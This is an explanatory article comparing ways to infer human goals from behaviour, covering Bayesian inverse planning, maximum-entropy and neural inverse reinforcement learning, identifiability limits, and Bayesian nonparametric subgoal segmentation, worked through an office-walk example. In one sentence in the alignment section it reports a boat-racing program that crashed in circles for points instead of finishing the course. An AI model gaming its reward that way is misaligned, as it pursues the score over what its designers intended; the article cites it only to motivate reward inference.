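# Inferring human goals and subgoals from behaviour: Bayesian segmentation and flexible reward functions compared

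## Inferring what a person wants from what they do

Preference inference means working out what someone wants from their behaviour. People do it constantly, such as when they guess why a colleague has stood up or where the car ahead will turn. Computer scientists want programs to do it too, mainly so that a machine can learn a task by watching or help with a goal that nobody has spelled out. A recording of behaviour shows only movements, so the program has to assume what form a person's preferences can take. One family of methods assumes a sequence or set of goals and subgoals and divides the behaviour among them. Another fits a single scoring rule to all of the behaviour. This rule may be anything from a weighted sum of features to a neural network.

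A short walk illustrates the difference. An office is a row of five squares. From west to east, they are a printer room, a corridor square, a desk, another corridor square and a kitchen. A person walks from the desk two squares west to the printer room, four squares east to the kitchen, and two squares west back to the desk. The problem is to infer what the person wanted.

One answer is a plan to go to the printer room, then the kitchen, then the desk. Another answer gives every square a score for how much the person likes being there, perhaps high for the two rooms and low for the corridor. Unlike the plan, the scores have no order or end, and they leave it unclear why someone who likes the printer room would walk out of it.

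### States, actions and rewards

A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states an agent passed through and, usually, the actions it took. In the office the states are squares, the actions are west, east and stay, and the trajectory has eight moves.

The usual model of such a setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function and a discount factor. Every move in the office succeeds, so the transition probabilities are all 0 or 1.

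A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "walk west until you reach the printer room". Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, let a policy depend on everything the agent has seen so far. They call it Markov if it depends only on the latest state, and stationary if it does not change over time. A deterministic policy that is both Markov and stationary cannot produce the office walk, because the person left the desk once heading west and once heading east.

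A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action, and the observer assumes that the agent tries to maximise the total over time. A reward of 1 on the kitchen and 0 elsewhere makes the kitchen a goal. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 two steps away contributes 0.81. The Q-value of an action is the expected total discounted reward from taking it in a given state and acting optimally afterwards. A person who goes east from the desk reaches the kitchen in two steps and collects 1 at every step from then on, so the Q-value of going east is 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. The Q-value is 7.3 for staying at the desk for one step and 6.6 for stepping west.

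### Why scores for places cannot reproduce the walk

Suppose the person acts optimally for some fixed set of scores, one per square, and can always choose to stay put. When they step from the desk into the corridor, the corridor must be worth at least as much as the desk, counting all future rewards, or they would have stayed. When they later step back, the desk must be worth at least as much as the corridor. The walk crosses every boundary between neighbouring squares in both directions, so all five squares must have equal value. That can only happen if all five have the same score, which means the person has no preference among them.

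Assigning rewards to moves as well as squares relaxes this limit a little. A bonus for walking over standing still would make the walk optimal, along with every other walk that never pauses. But a stationary reward, which depends only on the current state and action and does not change during the trajectory, gives the same Q-values at the desk on every visit, so west cannot have the higher value on the first visit and east on the second.

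Researchers who study subgoals often use examples of this kind. Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had a simulated agent leave a square, visit three others and return, and remarked that a single reward function could account for the loop only with added "temporal elements". Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, object that representing such behaviour with one reward function requires many redundant rewards on states and actions. Their objection is more to the number of rewards than to whether one function can work, since one can reward each move on a loop that never crosses itself.

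Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be captured by any reward function that ignores history. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the task is to take the first action in at least one state. Three policies do this and one does not, but any such reward function that makes the three equally optimal makes the fourth optimal too. The result depends on requiring the three policies to be equally good. If they only have to be better than the fourth, a suitable reward function exists.

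Enlarging the state gets around the difficulty in the office. The state can also record how far the errand has got: nothing done, printer room visited, or kitchen visited after that. Five squares and three stages make fifteen states, and a single reward for being at the desk with both visits done now makes the eight-move walk optimal. This is valid, but it moves the order of the errand from the reward into the state, and the state's designer has to know in advance which facts to record.

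### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that achieves high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. IRL is one form of preference inference. Another is inverse planning, which infers the goal that would lead a rational planner to act as observed.

Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave early algorithms for it. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) replaced the single best reward function with a probability distribution over reward functions. Meanwhile, cognitive scientists were building similar models of how people interpret one another's actions. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2005) set out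 one such model, and *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) developed and tested a fuller version.

The main reason to infer a person's objective, rather than just copy their behaviour, is that the objective can still apply when the environment changes. Arora and Doshi (2018) point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a slight change can make a learned policy unusable while the reward function still holds. For example, if the firm moves the printer to the east end of the office, a program that learned to walk west will fail, but the goal of getting to the printer will still be correct.

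Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, has another reason to infer goals from behaviour, because objectives that designers write by hand often go wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a program for a boat-racing game that never finished the course, because crashing round in circles earned a higher score. Inferring the objective from people's behaviour avoids writing the score by hand, but an assistant that infers the wrong objective and acts on it still pursues the wrong thing. An assistant that took the office walk for a fondness for kitchens rather than an errand might offer to move the desk there, when fetching the printing would presumably be more useful.

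### Bayes' rule for goals

Bayesian methods treat the goal as an unknown and the actions as evidence about it. In the form that Baker and colleagues use:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}, \text{environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{environment}) \times P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment})$$

The term on the left is the posterior, the probability of a goal once the observer has seen the actions. It is proportional to the prior (how probable the goal was beforehand) times the likelihood (how probable those actions would be if the person had that goal). The environment matters because the same step can be a shortcut in one building and a detour in another.

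In a crude action model for the office, the person takes the right action for their goal with probability 0.8 at every step, and each of the two other actions with probability 0.1. The right action is to step towards the goal, or to stay once there, and walking into an end wall counts as an action. The candidate goals are the three places, with equal priors. After the first two steps west, the printer room has a posterior probability of 97%. After the next four steps, all east, the kitchen has 97%. After the last two steps west, each place is back at its prior probability of one third.

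The inference changes when we add two more candidates. One is the ordered plan, and the other is a person with no preference, who is equally likely to take any of the three actions at every step.

| Candidate objective | Moves that suit it | Probability of all eight moves |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the printer room | 4 of 8 | 0.00004 |
| Reach the kitchen | 4 of 8 | 0.00004 |
| Reach the desk | 4 of 8 | 0.00004 |
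| No preference | any | 0.00015 |
| Printer room, then kitchen, then desk | 8 of 8 | 0.17 |

The walk is 4,096 times more probable under the plan than under any single destination. If an observer initially thought the plan was a hundred times less likely than each destination, and considered only the plan and the three destinations, they would now give the plan a probability of about 93%. It is reasonable to give the plan a lower starting probability, because there are far more possible plans than places. In their 2005 model, Baker and colleagues made simple goals (such as "get to the cheese", for a mouse in a maze) more probable beforehand, by a fixed factor, than goals with a required stop on the way.

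Working systems use the same rule. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes assistance software that shares control of a moving device with its user. After every input, the software updates the probability of each target according to how far the input departs from the best one for that target. The developers calibrated these updates on 1,968 cursor movements with known targets. But evidence can build up slowly. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), a Bayesian model of this type picked the right goal in 34.8% of test cases after half of the path and in 67.7% after nine tenths of it.

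### Three choices behind every method

To use Bayes' rule, a researcher must decide which objectives are possible, how an objective produces actions, and how probable each objective is before any actions are observed. Researchers who don't explicitly use the rule still make these choices, if only by leaving most objectives out.

Ramachandran and Amir allow any assignment of rewards to states, up to a limit on the rewards' size. Their priors vary with the problem. One is uniform, others favour rewards near zero, and another, meant for planning problems, favours a few states with high rewards among many with low ones. The 2005 model of Baker and colleagues allows only a destination, or a destination with one required stop. The two teams use nearly the same action model, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its Q-value, an assumption called softmax rationality. They differ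 mostly in the set of objectives they allow and the prior over it. Michini and How also use this action model, and let different actions in one trajectory serve different subgoals.

The choices also trade off against each other. Baker and colleagues open their 2009 paper with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards the same destination as before. She may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and set off on the next one. An observer whose model allows only one fixed destination has to pick the first explanation, because only noise in her actions could then account for the turn. If the model also allows changing goals or subgoals, the turn can become evidence about what she wants.

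Action models can include more than noise. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), actions depend on the person's beliefs as well as their goal, and the observer infers both together. Someone who walks to a printer room that no longer has a printer may want to print something and believe the printer is still there.

### No unique answer without assumptions

If every square in the office has a score of 1 and γ = 0.9, every possible walk is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and so is standing still for ever. Every action is then optimal in every state, so this reward function fits any behaviour. Michini and How use the constant reward to show that IRL is ill-posed. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with first noticing the problem, which arises even with a reward of zero everywhere.

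A probabilistic action model partly reduces this ambiguity. If indifferent people act at random, the constant reward gives the office walk a probability of only 0.00015. This is far below the plan's 0.17, but almost four times the probability under any single destination. Other ambiguities remain. Ramachandran and Amir describe a small MDP in which the agent keeps returning to a state from which it moves at random to one of three states, including the one it is already in. A high reward on any of the three could reasonably explain this behaviour.

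The action model helps by assuming something about how people act, and behaviour alone cannot supply that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function plus a planner that turns rewards into actions. They show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The office worker may have wanted to make each of those moves and chosen well. They may instead have hated every move and reliably chosen the worst option, or wanted nothing and followed a habit. Statisticians usually handle this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest account, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here because absurd pairs like the last two are among the simplest available. That part of their case is semi-formal, since simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it, but the basic result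 does not depend on it. Some assumption about the person's reward or planning has to come from outside the data.

Anyone inferring an objective therefore has to decide how much structure to assume in it. Some structure is needed to rule out constant rewards and similar ones, but too much may exclude the true objective, as happened to the observer who considered only single destinations.

There are arguments for assuming a good deal of structure in people's goals. Baker and colleagues argued in 2005 that the objectives people attribute to one another are much more structured and constrained than those of conventional IRL. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) likewise recommends building reward functions out of parts, because human goals have parts. For example, a hungry person may decide to cook, which requires ingredients. The order in which the cook collects them does not matter, however,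 so a method that assumed a strict sequence would mistake an accidental order for a preference. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) goes further and infers goals as short computer programs, which can state subgoals and impose an order only where there is one. This greatly enlarges the set of possible objectives, so the method relies more on the prior to choose among them.

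## Fitting one flexible reward function to all the behaviour

Most IRL methods assume that one reward function lies behind everything a person did, and they search for it by repeated guessing. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe the search as two alternating updates, one to the reward function and one to the policy. Arora and Doshi give a fuller version, which comes down to four steps:

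1. Pick a formula for the reward with adjustable parameters, and guess their values.
2. Solve the MDP with that reward function, to find how an agent who held it would behave.
3. Compare this behaviour with the demonstrations.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce the difference, and return to step 2 until the difference is small enough.

Suppose someone in the office walks from the desk to the kitchen and stays there. The program might first guess a reward of 1 for the printer room and 0 elsewhere. An agent with that reward would walk west to the printer room instead of to the kitchen, so the program lowers the printer room's reward, raises the kitchen's and tries again.

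Step 2 takes most of the time. It is quick with five squares, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe a state. A robot arm with six joints, each in one of ten positions, has a million states. If the state also records one of ten speeds for each joint, there are a trillion. The program has to solve a problem of this size again after every adjustment to the reward. Researchers have looked for shortcuts, such as reusing the solution for an earlier, similar guess, or improving the policy only a little before changing the reward again.

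### Weighted features and one number per state

The simplest common formula is a weighted sum of features:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\phi_i(s,a)$$

A researcher chooses the features φ in advance, and the program learns the weights w. For a driver crossing a city, the features might be the speed limit and the number of stop signs, as Gammelli and colleagues suggest. In a well-known early application, researchers learned a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features and used those preferences to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

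The expected feature count of a policy is the discounted total of a feature along a trajectory, averaged over the trajectories that the policy produces. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its expected feature counts. Two policies with the same counts are therefore equally good, whatever the weights are. Apprenticeship learning, a method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, uses this fact by looking for a policy whose counts match the expert's. Such a policy does as well as the expert by the expert's own standards, even if the learned weights are wrong. This makes the method suitable for copying a skill but less useful for finding out what the expert wanted.

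Maximum-margin methods choose, from the reward functions that fit, one that makes the demonstrated behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. Ng and Russell's early algorithm maximises the gap between the best action in each state and the next best, with a penalty on large rewards. A later method, maximum margin planning, compares whole policies and requires the demonstrated one to beat the others by a margin. The margin rules out constant rewards, which fit the behaviour only because they make every option equally good. But researchers chose this rule to break ties, and nothing in the behaviour shows that people's preferences have wide margins.

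All these methods depend on the list of features. If the list omits street noise, the program cannot infer that a driver avoids it, and may attribute the driver's choices to some other feature of quiet roads.

A table avoids the problem by giving every state its own reward. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL can work this way. Their algorithm samples from the posterior by taking a random walk through the possible tables, spending more time on the more probable ones. Every new table needs its own Q-values, so a walk of ten thousand steps can mean solving ten thousand MDPs. The observer can use the samples to see which rewards remain uncertain. Arora and Doshi describe an extension that asks the expert for more demonstrations in the states where the posterior is most uncertain. A table's main drawback is that it does not generalise. Learning that someone likes one kitchen reveals nothing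 about the kitchen on the next floor, unless the prior links the two.

### Maximum entropy

Many different patterns of behaviour can have the same average feature counts. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, picks the most random of them, so that the model commits to nothing beyond the counts. If f(τ) is the vector of feature counts of a trajectory τ, and f̄ is the average over the demonstrations, the problem is:

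$$\max_P \; -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau)\,f(\tau) = \bar f, \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1$$

When every action has a certain outcome, the solution makes a trajectory's probability grow exponentially with its total reward:

$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{e^{\,w\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\,w\cdot f(\tau')}$$

The average log-probability of the demonstrations is then w·f̄ − log Z(w). Its gradient, which shows how to change the weights to improve the fit, is the observed feature counts minus the expected ones:

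$$\nabla_w L = \bar f - \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid w)\, f(\tau)$$

Suppose a camera in the office records ten people, each making two moves from the desk. Six end in the kitchen, two in the printer room and two somewhere else. The two features are ending in the kitchen and ending in the printer room, so the observed counts are 0.6 and 0.2. There are nine possible sequences of two moves, of which one leads to the kitchen and one to the printer room. With both weights at zero, all nine are equally likely and both expected counts are 0.11. The program adds the gradient to the weights and repeats.

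| | Weights (kitchen, printer room) | Expected counts | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0 | 0.11, 0.11 | +0.49, +0.09 |
| After one update | 0.49, 0.09 | 0.17, 0.11 | +0.43, +0.09 |
| At the end | 3.04, 1.95 | 0.60, 0.20 | 0, 0 |

The final weights make the walk to the kitchen three times as probable as the walk to the printer room, which matches the recordings, where six walks go to the kitchen and two to the printer room.

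Without discounting, however, feature counts do not depend on the order of visits. The errand from the desk to the printer room, then the kitchen and back has the same counts as the errand that visits the kitchen first, so both lead to the same weights. Discounting makes timing matter, but in a misleading way. With γ = 0.9, the visit to the printer room after two moves counts for 0.81 and the kitchen visit after six counts for 0.53, so the fit would give the printer room a higher weight simply because it came first.

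When actions have uncertain outcomes, researchers usually define the model through the policy. The agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(R(s_t,a_t) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,H(\pi(s_t))\right)\right]$$

H is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in a state, and 1/β sets the weight of entropy relative to reward. This model, maximum causal entropy, resembles softmax rationality, except that the Q-values also include the entropy of the agent's later choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) motivates it with a traveller who can take a direct train or a route with several changes. The second route is slightly faster if every connection works. An optimal agent might take it, but someone who expects to make occasional mistakes may well prefer the direct train.

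### Neural networks, and what they leave fixed

A neural network can replace the weighted sum. The gradient keeps its form, except that the network's gradient replaces the features. For each trajectory, the program adds up how the reward at each step would respond to a small change in the network's parameters. It then subtracts the total for the policy's trajectories from the total for the demonstrated ones. Deep maximum-entropy IRL, by Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues, trains a reward network with this kind of gradient. Guided cost learning, by Chelsea Finn and colleagues, also handles environments with unknown transition probabilities, by sampling trajectories from a policy that improves along with the reward.

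Adversarial IRL trains a network, which supplies the reward, to distinguish demonstrated moves from the policy's moves, while the policy learns to make moves that the network cannot distinguish from demonstrated ones. This method can be hard to train. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) left it out of their comparison in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* because it performed poorly despite extensive tuning, and they note that other researchers had the same trouble.

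A large network can approximate almost any function of its inputs, but the reward it represents is still limited because those inputs are normally just the current state and action. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, a fixed feature map turns these two into a vector, which contains nothing about how the person got there. The office has five squares and three actions, so even a network with a million parameters produces only 15 numbers, which would fit in a small table. Networks are useful when the table would be too large to fill, because they can generalise from the states in the data to similar ones.

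This limits how well any such reward can explain the original office walk. The person moved once in each direction from the desk and from each of the two corridor squares. A policy that depends only on the current square does best by giving each of those six moves a probability of one half, so the whole walk has a probability of at most 1/64, or 0.016, compared with 0.17 under the ordered plan. A reward with a large enough bonus for moving rather than standing still gets arbitrarily close to this limit, so one of the best-fitting rewards describes a person who likes walking but has no preference about where to go.

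A researcher can raise the limit on how well a reward function fits the behaviour by adding progress through the errand to the state, or by letting the reward function change during the trajectory, as some segmentation methods do. Adding more parameters cannot raise this limit.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

Even when the true reward is among the candidates, unlimited data may leave others that fit equally well. Many of these come from potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s), the potential, for every state, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

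$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Designers add shaping terms on purpose to speed up learning, as Roy (2024) explains in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A robot that earns a reward only at its destination may wander for a long time before it learns anything. Small rewards for getting closer can help, but they can also lead it to run in circles to collect them repeatedly. Shaping terms avoid this problem because they cancel out over an endless trajectory, apart from −Φ of the starting state. The agent's actions cannot change that amount, so the optimal policies stay the same.

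The same property can mislead an observer. Suppose the person only wants to be in the kitchen, which has a reward of 1, and γ = 0.9. If we give the desk a potential of 10 and every other square 0, the new reward is 9 for arriving at the desk from the corridor, −10 for leaving it and −1 for each step of staying there. At the desk, the Q-values for going east, staying and going west fall from 8.1, 7.3 and 6.6 to −1.9, −2.7 and −3.4. Each falls by 10, so the gaps between them, and therefore the softmax probabilities, stay the same. An observer who read the new rewards as likes and dislikes would conclude that the person loves coming back to their desk.

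Skalse and Abate describe a second source of ambiguity, which they call redistribution. Suppose a printer jams half the time. One person values a printed page at 2 and a jam at 0, while another values both at 1, perhaps because they only want a break from their desk. Pressing the button is worth 1 on average to both, so they press it equally often. In general, an observer can infer only the expected reward of an action from behaviour, and can divide that reward among the possible outcomes in any way that keeps the average the same.

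Skalse and Abate prove that, for softmax rationality and maximum causal entropy, two reward functions produce the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and redistribution. This assumes that the observer knows the transition probabilities, γ and β. The observer can then also determine the overall scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward widens the gaps between Q-values and makes the person's choices more consistent. If the observer does not know β, however, doubling the rewards and halving β gives the same behaviour.

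An observer who assumes perfectly optimal behaviour learns less, because such behaviour shows which actions are best but very little about how the others compare. In the kitchen example, standing for ever in the corridor square next to the kitchen is originally as worthless as standing at the desk. Adding a reward of 0.5 to that square makes standing there better than standing at the desk, but the best action stays the same everywhere.

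Restricting the form of the reward reduces the ambiguity. If rewards in the office can depend only on the current square, shaping can only add the same constant to every square's reward. This is because the person can always stay or step to a neighbouring square, so the potential must be the same everywhere for the shaped reward to depend only on the current square. With β known, unlimited data from a softmax-rational person would determine every square's score up to that constant. However, the restriction also rules out rewards for moves, such as a liking for walking.

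The remaining ambiguity does no harm if the program uses the reward in the environment where it was learned. With the right behaviour model and unlimited data, every reward that fits under softmax rationality or maximum causal entropy ranks all policies in the same order as the person's own reward. Under the optimality model, every reward that fits at least has the same optimal policies as the person's own.

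Neither guarantee holds in a changed environment. Once a technician repairs the printer, pressing the button is worth 2 to the first person and still 1 to the second, but their earlier behaviour doesn't show which person is which. This weakens the main argument for inferring rewards instead of copying behaviour. Even if the person's actual reward still applies after the change, another reward that fits the same data might not.

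### When the behaviour model is wrong

The results so far assume that the observer knows how people turn rewards into actions. In practice the model is always somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors each model tolerates if the aim is to rank all policies correctly:

| Assumed behaviour | Reward functions that fit equally well | Tolerable errors in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | All with the same best actions in every state | None, and the ranking is usually out of reach even without errors |
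| Softmax rationality | Those that differ by shaping and redistribution | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Those that differ by shaping and redistribution | A wrong weight on randomness |

The softmax model does better if the aim is only to find the optimal policy. It then works even if the probabilities of mistakes don't follow the softmax formula, as long as the best actions are the most probable ones in every state and every action has some chance of being chosen. It can fail if someone's most frequent choice is a mistake, such as taking the long way round out of habit.

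Errors in the discount factor are more serious. Suppose again that the person wants to be in the kitchen and that γ = 0.9. The program has found a reward function that includes a shaping term with a potential of −1,000 on the desk. This term has no effect on behaviour at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.91 it no longer cancels out. It adds a reward of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for every step that ends at the desk, compared with 1 for the kitchen. An agent with this discount factor would go to the desk and stay there.

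This kind of ambiguity also prevents an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor from reliably inferring the reward function. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies in the same order. They prove that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the person's, no method based on the standard models can guarantee an error below 0.5. The same holds if the observer's transition probabilities are slightly wrong. Both errors are likely in practice. Researchers often choose the discount factor for convenience, and psychologists have found that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic (steep over short delays and shallow over long ones), which no single discount factor can reproduce.

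These are worst-case results, though. The example needed a potential a thousand times larger than the real reward. A limit on the size of rewards, or a prior that favours small ones, would exclude it. The theorems rule out a guarantee, but they do not show how often a working program would end up with such a reward.

The paper also shows that arbitrarily small changes in the observed policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the proof relies on people whose rewards are almost zero everywhere. Skalse and Abate accept that such people may be rare. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong behaviour models caused large errors but better models reduced them. So it is still worth improving the behaviour model, even if nobody can make it perfect.

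### Convergence to a good fit

The search may also fail to find the best-fitting reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the likelihood has no local peaks below its maximum, so a search that keeps increasing the likelihood will reach that maximum. This is not generally true of neural networks, so most earlier guarantees covered only linear rewards. Zhang and colleagues extended them to overparameterised networks, which have far more units than they need to fit the data.

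Their reward network has one hidden layer of m units, and a second network of the same kind estimates the Q-values. In each round, the program makes one small improvement to the Q-values, updates the policy, draws one demonstrated trajectory and one from the policy, and adjusts the reward based on the difference between them. It takes larger steps for the Q-values than for the reward, so that the policy keeps up with the changing reward.

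Zhang and colleagues prove that the policy's average error shrinks in proportion to K^(−1/8) after K rounds, down to a remainder that depends on the network's width. Halving the error therefore takes up to 256 times as many rounds. They also analysed a version with an inner loop, where halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds. But its rounds get longer as the search goes on, so it also needs about 256 times as many Q-value updates.

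The second main result is that, in the limit of very wide reward networks, any point where the search settles is a best possible fit to the demonstrations, not a false peak. This is because, for a fixed policy, the objective is concave in the network's parameters, apart from an error that shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the network's width.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on four simulated walking and running robots, with one expert trajectory for each. The learned policies reached between 83% and 99.5% of the expert's score. Behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions by supervised learning, never reached more than 13%. The experiments used two hidden layers of 64 units and a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so they support the general approach more than the theorems. The tasks also suit a stationary reward, since a robot that has to keep running forwards has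 nothing to finish.

The paper's final result shows that, with enough demonstrations, the fitted reward explains the expert's behaviour almost as well as the true reward does. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that the algorithm can in theory recover the true reward. The robots' scores don't establish that conclusion either, because they measure how well the learned policy performs, not how close the learned reward is to the true one.

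Zhang and colleagues argue that the best parameters are unique, citing the approximate concavity and an assumption about the Q-values. But a concave function can have a flat top, and potential shaping produces one here. A shaped version of the true reward leads to the same policy and so to the same likelihood, which means the program cannot distinguish between the two.

Reaching the ceiling also does not show that the person's objective was among the candidates. If the demonstration were the original office walk, a perfect search over rewards for the current square and action would approach the ceiling of 1/64. But it might find a reward for walking about when the person was running an errand.

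## Dividing behaviour among subgoals with a Bayesian mixture

A stationary reward fails on the office walk because the same scores have to account for every move. Michini and How dropped that requirement in 2012 with Bayesian nonparametric IRL (BNIRL), which lets different moves serve different subgoals and gives each subgoal a very simple reward function. The program infers where the subgoals are, how many there are and which moves served each one. "Nonparametric" means that nobody has to fix the number of subgoals in advance.

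Statisticians call this kind of model a mixture. Each observation comes from one of several sources, but the data do not show which. In BNIRL the observations are actions and the sources are subgoals.

### Subgoals as rewards on single states

In the basic version, a subgoal g is one state, with this reward function:

$$R_g(s) = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } s = g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

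The constant c is positive. The person chooses actions by softmax rationality, using the Q-values for that reward function:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a,g)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a',g)}}$$

In the office, the Q-values at the desk for someone heading to the kitchen were 8.1 for going east, 7.3 for staying and 6.6 for going west. With β = 1, these give probabilities of 60%, 27% and 13%. With β = 3, the probability of going east rises to 91%.

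A subgoal still applies after the person reaches it. Someone whose only subgoal was the kitchen would walk there and stay forever, apart from occasional mistakes. In BNIRL, people leave the kitchen because their next move serves a different subgoal.

### A prior over ways of grouping the actions

BNIRL uses the Chinese restaurant process (CRP) to assign a prior probability to every partition, meaning every way of dividing the actions into groups that share a subgoal. In the CRP, customers enter a restaurant one at a time, and each joins an occupied table or starts a new one. The customers stand for actions and the tables for groups. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (2011) traces the metaphor to Pitman and Dubins, who were thinking of the seemingly endless seating in San Francisco's Chinese restaurants.

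If z_i is the group of action i, and n_j is the number of earlier actions in group j, the rule is:

$$P(z_i = j \mid z_1,\dots,z_{i-1}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{n_j}{i-1+\eta} & \text{for an existing group } j \\[2ex] \dfrac{\eta}{i-1+\eta} & \text{for a new group} \end{cases}$$

Large groups therefore tend to grow larger, and the concentration parameter η controls how likely an action is to start a new group. With η = 1, the second action joins the first with probability 1/2, and the hundredth starts a new group with probability 1/100. Michini notes in his doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration* (2013), that the expected number of groups grows roughly as η log N for N actions. With η = 1, a thousand actions form about seven groups on average.

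Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole partition. *Simple approximate MAP Inference for Dirichlet processes* (2014) states the result for N actions in K groups of sizes n₁ to n_K, which we can write as:

$$P(z) = \frac{\eta^K \prod_{k=1}^{K} (n_k - 1)!}{\eta(\eta+1)\cdots(\eta+N-1)}$$

This formula depends only on the sizes of the groups, so the order of the actions makes no difference and the model is exchangeable. A group can contain actions from separate parts of the trajectory, such as two visits to the same kitchen.

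### The full model

According to the model, the person picks a group for each action by the CRP rule. If the group is new, they draw a subgoal for it from a prior P(g). They then choose the action by softmax rationality for that group's subgoal. The joint probability is the product of three parts:

$$P(a, z, g \mid s) = \underbrace{\prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi(a_i \mid s_i, g_{z_i})}_{\text{action likelihood}} \times \underbrace{P(z)}_{\text{partition prior}} \times \underbrace{\prod_{j=1}^{K} P(g_j)}_{\text{subgoal prior}}$$

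Extra subgoals can raise the action likelihood because each then has fewer actions to explain. The two priors usually counter this by favouring fewer subgoals. Without the priors, the program could give every action its own subgoal and learn very little.

Michini and How present this as a model of the observed state-action pairs. Šošić and colleagues point out that it models only the actions given the states, since it doesn't specify how the states are generated.

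### One subgoal or two

Suppose a corridor has five states, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. A person walks from 1 to 5 and back to 1, making eight moves. To keep the arithmetic simple, we replace the softmax formula with fixed probabilities of 0.9 for a move towards the current subgoal and 0.1 for a move away from it. The step from state 5 to state 4 counts as a move away from 5.

One explanation is that all eight moves served a single subgoal at state 5. Four moves go towards it and four go away, so the likelihood is 0.9⁴ × 0.1⁴ = 0.000066. The likelihood is the same for any other state in the corridor, because four of the eight moves always go towards it. The other explanation has two subgoals, state 5 for the first four moves and state 1 for the last four. Every move then goes towards its subgoal, and the likelihood is 0.9⁸ = 0.43, which is 6,561 times higher.

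The priors reduce this advantage. The CRP formula has the same denominator for both partitions. The numerator is η × 7! for one group of eight and η² × 3! × 3! for two groups of four, so the ratio is 36η/5,040, or η/140. With a uniform prior over the five states, the second subgoal costs another factor of 1/5. The posterior odds are therefore:

$$\frac{P(\text{two subgoals} \mid \text{walk})}{P(\text{one subgoal} \mid \text{walk})} = 6{,}561 \times \frac{\eta}{140} \times \frac{1}{5} \approx 9.4\,\eta$$

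Under BNIRL, two subgoals are more probable than one if η is above about 0.11; otherwise one is more probable. Eight moves are too few to settle the number of subgoals, so the answer depends on the value of η that the researcher chose beforehand.

More data makes that choice less important. If the person repeats the walk, the best partition with two subgoals puts all the outward moves in one group and all the return moves in the other. The table gives the probability of two subgoals if we consider only these two explanations.

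| Round trips | Odds for two subgoals | η = 0.001 | η = 0.1 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 × η | 0.9% | 48% | 90% |
| 2 | 167 × η | 14% | 94% | 99.4% |
| 3 | 3,481 × η | 78% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

Michini used η = 0.001 in tests with a radio-controlled car and found that the results were not particularly sensitive to it. One of his recordings lasted 30 seconds at 100 samples a second, giving about 3,000 actions, so the likelihood could easily outweigh the prior. Some of that weight is artificial because the model counts every sample as separate evidence, although a driver's steering hardly changes in a hundredth of a second. Doubling the sampling rate would roughly square the likelihood ratio even if the driving were the same.

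### The limit on stationary policies

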